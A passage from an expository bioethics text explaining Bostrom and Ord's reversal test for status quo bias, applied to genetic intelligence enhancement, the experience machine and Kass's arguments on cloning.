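In 2006, Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed another way to find mistaken intuitions, which tests for status quo bias, an unjustified preference for the way things already are. When someone thinks that changing a trait in one direction would have bad consequences, Bostrom and Ord ask whether changing it in the other direction would be bad too. If the person says yes, they must believe that the trait is already at or near its best level, and they should be able to explain why. If they can't, we have some reason to suspect status quo bias.

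Suppose a safe genetic treatment could raise the average intelligence score from 100 to 105, and someone opposes it because of the effects on society. They presumably wouldn't want the average to fall to 95 either. But the present average results from many accidents of evolution and history, so it would be surprising if it were exactly the best one for people today.

One good explanation is that evolution may have balanced intelligence against other traits, although it would have done so for people who lived very differently and often went hungry. Others are that the treatment could have unknown side effects, or that the change itself could be disruptive even if the new level would be better.

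Bostrom and Ord account for the drawbacks of change itself by adding a second step. In their example, a chemical is about to get into the water supply and lower the average score from 100 to 95. People use the genetic treatment to add 5 points, so the average stays at 100. Years later the chemical disappears, and the average will rise to 105 unless someone puts the chemical back. Hardly anyone would want to do that. Someone who would keep the average at 105 but opposed raising it from 100 needs a reason other than the belief that 100 is better.

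People do seem to change their answers in this way. Most say they would refuse to plug into the philosopher Robert Nozick's "experience machine," which would give them a lifetime of perfectly happy illusions. But according to Caviola and Greene, when researchers asked people to imagine they were already in such a machine, most preferred to stay. This suggests that attachment to the life they know explains part of the original refusal. However, the researchers also told them that life outside would be different or worse, which may also have influenced their answers.

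Kass considers a similar challenge from a friend, who asks whether he would have to defend cloning if it were the natural way humans reproduced and someone then invented sex. Kass answers that there could be no human life without sexual reproduction. Only sexual animals have to look beyond themselves for a partner, and he traces love, sociability and much of human aspiration to that search.

This is the kind of explanation the reversal test requires, because it gives a reason the present arrangement is good beyond its being natural. But it falls far short of justifying a ban. Even if human love depends on our being a sexual species, we would still be one if a few thousand people were clones. Kass expects almost everyone who can conceive naturally to keep doing so.

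A defender of sanctity can answer more directly that the test is about consequences. Someone who refuses to let a restorer make an old fresco either brighter or darker may think that nobody should repaint it, even if its present brightness isn't ideal. In the same way, someone can object to deliberately raising or lowering human intelligence without believing that the best average IQ is 100. They can also refuse to put the chemical back, because that would be another deliberate alteration. These answers are consistent, so the test gives no evidence of bias.

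This answer is coherent, but they must also decide whether people may use the genetic treatment to protect themselves from the chemical. If they say no, they must accept a preventable loss of intelligence. If they say yes because the treatment only restores what is natural, they need a way to tell restoring from altering, which was also the difficulty with HIV resistance. And since better nutrition and schooling can also raise intelligence scores, they have to explain why it is wrong to achieve the same improvement by changing genes.
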